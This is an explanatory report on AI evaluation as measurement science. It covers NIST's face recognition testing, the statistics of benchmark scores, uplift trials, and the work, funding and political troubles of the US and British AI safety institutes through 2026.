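Face recognition suits NIST because the task stays the same and every question has a known answer. Government records show whether two photographs are of the same person, and NIST checks each algorithm against those records, roughly as a national laboratory checks a voltmeter against its own voltage standard. Errors are easy to count, and NIST has millions of photographs, so it can measure even very rare ones. A test of only 10,000 comparisons would be too small to estimate a false match rate of one in 10,000, because the algorithm would probably make at most two false matches.

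*For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Burtell and Toner, 2024) compares testing AI with testing drinking water. A regulator has to know what could make the water unsafe, how to detect it and how much of it is acceptable. In face recognition, NIST knows which errors to look for and can detect them. But Grother and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Policymakers have to decide that, because further testing would not settle it.

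Even these tests do not cover everything that affects results in real use. When investigators search a database for a suspect, the software may return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the suspect is among them. A person then reviews them, and the result depends heavily on that person's skill, which NIST did not test. NIST also did not use pictures from surveillance video or the internet. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure accuracy on the images their own systems handle.

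The tests also affect what developers work on. In 2017 NIST began giving developers figures on demographic differences, hoping they would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues concede that one of the main incentives the tests gave developers was to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to start reporting results in a way that would also push developers toward equal false match rates.

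### Open questions about language models

Staff at NIST's AI center have published a list of things evaluators do not yet know how to do. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measure, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. A benchmark of math problems measures how often a model answers them correctly, but people often report the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning. A model might do well by reproducing solutions to similar problems instead of reasoning. The gap between the test and the claim is small in face recognition, because the test has the system do the same task it does in use, which is deciding whether two photographs match.

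A related difficulty is that test results may not generalize beyond the test. A high score on medical exam questions does not show how a model will do with a patient who leaves out half their symptoms. Keller and colleagues ask how well pre-release tests predict a model's behavior after release, and how far results in one field apply to another.

Scores can also depend on the prompt, the text the tester gives the model. A model may score differently if the tester rewords the instructions or asks for the answer in another format. The face recognition tests avoid this problem because their only input is photographs.

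Leaked test questions can do more damage. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, and a model can then score well from memory. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in them. Keller and colleagues leave open whether publishing a benchmark helps or hinders later testing.

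Many reports also lack error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Many lack a human baseline too, which would show whether a diagnostic tool that is right 80 percent of the time is better or worse than a physician.

Most of these problems have at least partial remedies. A tester can try several prompts, keep the questions secret, calculate error bars and give the same test to people. Construct validity is harder to establish, because there is no agreed definition of mathematical reasoning to check a test against.

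NIST has responded partly with documentary standards. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on a draft called AI 800-2, and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points the center to their work on the reliability of AI agents. An agent that completes a task on Monday and fails at it on Tuesday may have a good average score and still be of little use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft in August, which covers how evaluation methods vary between applications. These drafts explain to others how to test, whereas NIST does the testing itself in the face recognition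 program. The center also tests individual AI models.

### How much uncertainty a score has

Suppose a language model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70 percent. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that the testers could have asked, the 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.064

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 64 to 76 percent. A second model answers 150 of the questions correctly, or 75 percent. If the two scores are independent, the margin on the gap between them is:

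1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.087

The gap is 5 points, give or take about 9, so the test does not show which model is better. By this calculation, a benchmark would need more than 600 questions for a 5-point gap to exceed the margin of error. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions, has 198.

The scores are probably not independent, however, because both models answered the same questions. Both will tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so an unusually easy set raises both scores together and has less effect on the gap. Testers can use this by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose both models are right on 135 questions and both are wrong on 45. Of the other 20, the second model alone is right on 15 and the first model alone on 5. The gap comes entirely from these 20 questions, and its margin is:

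1.96 × √((20/200 − 0.05²) / 200) ≈ 0.043

The gap is now 5 points, give or take about 4, so the second model is probably better at questions of this kind. How much the margin shrinks depends on how often the models agree. If they had disagreed on 80 questions, with the second model right on 45 and the first right on 35, the gap would still be 5 points but the margin would be 9 again.

In February 2026, NIST published a more general treatment, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two things a score of 70 percent can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 200 questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

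If a model always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would have no uncertainty, because the testers asked every question in the benchmark. Real models often answer the same question differently on another try, which creates some uncertainty that testers can reduce by asking each question several times. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because the testers may have picked unusually easy questions. The interval from 64 to 76 percent in the example describes generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

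AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. The method uses all the results together to estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, a model of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability *p*, where:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

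A model of ability 1 then has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27 percent chance for a question of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties of the test questions as random draws from a larger population, which makes it possible to estimate how the model would do on questions that are not on the test.

NIST's researchers tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but had narrower margins of error. The extra precision comes from assumptions, for example about how the difficulties of the questions are distributed. The margins can be misleading if these assumptions are wrong, but the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

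The analysis also found oddities in the benchmarks. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. But their results on any single table question were more consistent than their results on any single argument. The averages don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who needs a dependable system.

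A narrow margin of error does not show that a test measures the right thing, because the margin accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. Using 20,000 questions instead of 200 would shrink the margin on a score of 70 percent from about 6 points to 0.6. But if the model could answer the questions from memory, the testers would have a precise measurement of its memory. To find out whether the questions test reasoning, they need other evidence, such as whether models with higher scores also do better on unfamiliar problems or in real work.

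### The AI Technology Evaluation and the draft on uplift

In July 2026 NIST started its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which closely resembles the face recognition tests. Outside organizations supply original data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on data that the developers cannot see. In the program's road map, NIST (2026) explains that secrecy keeps the test data out of the models' training and lets NIST use data that the owners do not want to publish.

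NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in which a model receives text and an image and answers in text:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

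As in face recognition, the tasks are fixed and NIST can score the answers against a hidden key. On the genome test, an error rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points if the trials are independent. NIST plans to publish each score with its uncertainty and the model's name, which is more than the Bureau published for light bulbs.

The weakness of these tests is their narrow scope. In its *FAQs* about the program, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, which might allow some generalization. For now it has little to generalize from, because AITE began with three tests and results from a single model, and the first phase will add very few of either.

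The draft that NIST announced on November 24, 2026, deals with a problem much more like those on the center's list. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comments on SP 2400-801, which covers how to measure uplift, the amount by which AI improves people's performance at a task. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the center has since adopted in its name. The comment period runs until February 22, 2027, so these practices are not yet settled.

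Researchers can measure uplift with a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns who may use AI. Suppose 45 of 100 people succeed at a laboratory task with AI, and 30 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 points, but the margin of error is about 13, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Testers comparing two models can narrow the margin by giving both the same questions. Researchers cannot easily do the same by having each person try the task with and without AI, because people are no longer new to the task on their second attempt.

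Other problems have little to do with sample size. People in the group without AI may use it anyway, and some people in the group with AI may use it badly. The developer may replace the model before the trial ends. Construct validity is also a problem if the worry is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because researchers have to substitute a harmless task, and experts can disagree about whether success at it is good evidence of the real risk.

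*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for these trials, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It takes four kinds of validity from earlier work on experiments: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the task represents the ability being measured, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. It adds a principle of transparency, so that other researchers can repeat and verify a trial.

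An uplift trial has a human baseline, the group without AI, which many benchmarks lack. But NIST has no answer key for uplift like the one it has for photographs. Uplift depends on who takes part and how well they use the model, and it can change when a new model comes out or people get better at using the old one.

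## AI safety institutes as measurement bodies

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in November 2023. Such institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop testing methods, usually without the power to regulate. The British institute grew out of the taskforce that Clark had advised that July, and in 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US Commerce Department created its institute at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

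### Origins

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American institute, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that its mandate came from an executive order. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, told NIST to develop guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating AI. The institute probably went to NIST mainly because NIST already had technical staff and long relations with industry, and because the administration didn't have to wait for Congress to create a new agency. Britain put its institute inside a government department rather than in the National Physical Laboratory, which the 2021 proposal had mentioned as a possible home for such skills.

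No known document shows that Whittlestone and Clark's proposal caused either government to act. In their paper they thank Matt Clifford, an investor who later helped organize Britain's AI summit of November 2023, so at least one person close to British policy probably knew of the idea. Anthropic cited the paper in a 2023 memo to Congress, but it asked Congress to expand NIST's work, not to create a new institute. ChatGPT had appeared a year before the summit, and governments had many other reasons to want people who could test such systems.

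Taylor thinks the American institute was right to start with a consortium of more than 200 organizations, which spread common practices on matters such as child safety and defense against biological weapons. But Taylor thinks it went wrong in not having evaluation teams work inside and alongside the leading AI companies, which it lacked the money and access to do.

### Testing models before release

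The institutes get much more access than the 2021 proposal would have given governments, which was no more than an ordinary customer has. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

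Developers often give the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes a large difference to the measurement, because a model that refuses to help with hacking will do badly on a hacking test however skilled it is. A tester with the version customers use would partly be measuring the refusals.

However, the center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and a developer that disliked the results could share less next time. The Bureau of Standards did not need a manufacturer's permission to test light bulbs that the government had bought, and NIST can test any AI product on sale.

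### Two published tests

UK AISI regularly publishes its findings. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the analysis found the gap had shrunk that year.

For this analysis, UK AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on narrow tasks that measured particular hacking skills. It also tested them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities, to measure whether each model could plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

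The British and American bodies have also tested together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The best two models tested earlier had completed it six and seven times. The assessment notes that this network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, setting off security alerts carried no penalty, and its builders had deliberately included a path for the attack. Readers can take these conditions into account, much as the user of a calibrated meter can check the conditions on its certificate.

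Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the attempts are independent, one success in ten is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. Seven in ten is compatible with a rate from about 35 to 93 percent. A difference as large as one against seven is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the test cannot rank the model with six successes below the one with seven.

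The assessment also places models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 91 percent chance if it scored 400 points higher. The method is related to the formula for ability and difficulty in NIST's AI 800-3. The scale works a little like a unit, because testers can place results from different benchmarks on it. But a model's position depends on which tasks and models the testers used to build the scale, whereas any well-equipped laboratory can produce a volt from its definition. Kimi K3's position is especially uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

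### The US center in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the center but lost the job after four days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for three weeks, also became the center's acting head.

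Meanwhile the White House gave part of the center's subject area to other agencies. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a June 2 executive order let the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and set up a voluntary process for developers to submit them for review before release. The order also called for a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story and reports that some officials thought the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing.

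Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the center had lost two directors and why officials had blocked its reports.

The halt was not complete, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23, six weeks after the reported order. But it covered only hacking, and Khanna complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told it to study. By November, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center keeps most of its results private but still publishes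 guidance on how other testers should report theirs, including the draft on measuring uplift that NIST released on November 24.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is probably the reason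 for the center's new name.

### What the work costs

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. In 2023, Anthropic wanted to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million, which is more than the center receives in a year.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts the center's current funding at about $15 million a year. That includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version that would run basic evaluations and set basic standards. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the minimal version.

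These estimates depend heavily on salaries. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP based its staffing figures on similar organizations and on conversations with people who work in AI evaluation, who may be inclined to think that evaluation needs more staff. Still, the larger estimate of $84 million is about equal to the British budget, so it is not extravagant for a body of this kind.

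### The international network

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Before its first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the network seek agreement on safety practices, particularly companies' frameworks for managing risk. The network has since concentrated on measurement. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Measurement was probably easier for the members to agree on, since the American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name.

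The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is a documentary standard for outside evaluators who run existing tests on language models and use software to grade the answers. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, explain why the benchmark measures it, and compare the software's grades with human judgments on a sample of answers. That comparison is close to calibration, with people as the reference, although people can disagree about what makes a good answer. The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, uplift studies, or how to interpret results. The network will turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions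 in AI measurement* (2026).

National measurement laboratories not only share guidance but also check one another by measuring the same thing. For example, several laboratories might take turns measuring one voltage reference, each reporting a value and an uncertainty without knowing the others' results. The organizers then publish the differences. A difference larger than the combined uncertainty suggests a mistake.

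AI institutes could do something similar. Suppose two institutes separately gave the same model the same 400 tasks, and one reported a success rate of 62 percent and the other 54 percent. The margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, or smaller if the model tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. Chance would be a poor explanation for the 8-point gap, so the institutes could look for differences in their prompts, time limits or grading.

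The network's joint testing exercises, which began in 2024, come closest to a laboratory comparison, but their purpose has mostly been to work out common methods. The Kimi K3 assessment is less like one because the two institutes published a single joint set of results, so a reader cannot see whether the institutes would have reached the same results independently.

Under the guidance, graders should always apply the same criteria, but evaluators may adapt the prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. Two competent institutes testing the same model could then get different scores because one was better at drawing out its abilities. A comparison would show the difference in scores, but neither institute would necessarily have made an error.

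### NIST's neutrality

Some people who value NIST's reputation think AI safety work puts it at risk. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, argues that once NIST judges particular AI systems, interested parties will have a reason to influence the results. He would rather NIST develop measurement methods and tools. As an early sign of trouble, he cites reports that NIST staff threatened to resign in March 2024 over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with links to effective altruism, to lead AI safety work there. Even so, McBride thinks NIST is probably a good home for the AI safety institute.

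The opposite argument is that AI testing needs a neutral body, and few exist besides NIST. Budd writes that the center's experts have become a trusted resource for leading American AI companies. A company may hand an unreleased model to a measurement laboratory more readily than to a regulator that could punish it. The Bureau gained much of its early reputation by testing particular products, and NIST has published face recognition results for named developers for years. If NIST only wrote test methods, a less neutral body might apply them.

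McBride was right that political pressure would reach the institute. NIST's director had nearly lost his job in 1953 over the testing of one product, a battery additive. But the pressure in 2026 has mostly concerned who runs the center and what it may publish, and there is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of its results. The appointments of Christiano and Burns both caused disputes, partly because of where they had worked or whom they knew. Such disputes will be hard to avoid as long as most people who know how to test the largest models learn it at the companies that make them.

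### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could also bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measurement body might not connect with the right parts of government. A center that reports to the White House is at least unlikely to be ignored there, so the supporters' hope is reasonable.

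Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such changes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing program, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records.

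Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help an attacker. Officials reportedly ordered the pause amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and Budd, who wants the center to publish, welcomes the agency's involvement. Canada's institute, which favors as much openness as possible, would still withhold dangerous test data and ways to defeat safeguards, according to UK AISI.

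Taylor replies that cryptographers settled the question decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because outsiders can examine them. He wants the center to publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones. The comparison is imperfect, because a good cipher stays secure after publication, whereas a benchmark can become useless once its questions enter a model's training data. But evaluators can hide the questions and still publish the scores. NIST keeps its face photographs secret and publishes the error rates, and the Kimi K3 assessment reports the model's results on the simulated network without explaining how to repeat the attack.

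The order of June 2 also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. After the controversy over Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected NSA back door, NIST's advisers said that NIST must be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself. A center with $10 million and no permanent director is poorly equipped to do that. If the center also cannot publish, outside researchers cannot judge the advice for it.

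### A body to accredit evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that private auditors do most of the testing and that a federal clearinghouse oversee them. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that a company could not choose a lenient one. In the proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is exaggerated, since the British and American institutes also test models, but those tests are voluntary too.

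NIST already accredits private laboratories, and since 1995 it has run a program that validates cryptographic products after accredited laboratories have tested them against a published standard. An AI clearinghouse could check that an auditor was independent, kept good records and reported its margins of error. But it would have more trouble checking whether the auditor's tests measured the right thing, because the network's guidance covers only one kind of test and leaves out agents.

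Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body, funded by the leading AI companies, that would test models they volunteered up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Industry would also fund the clearinghouse, but no company would pay an auditor it had chosen.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent. The same decisions could weaken a federal clearinghouse, and a president who controlled it could influence which firms it accredited. But if many firms did the testing, an order to one office would be less likely to stop all the reports.

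Because the fees are optional, a company that expected bad results could stay out. Taylor suggests a way to discourage this, though he is writing about the center's tests. Federal agencies could refuse to buy an AI system unless it came with evidence from public tests, including the uncertainty of the results.
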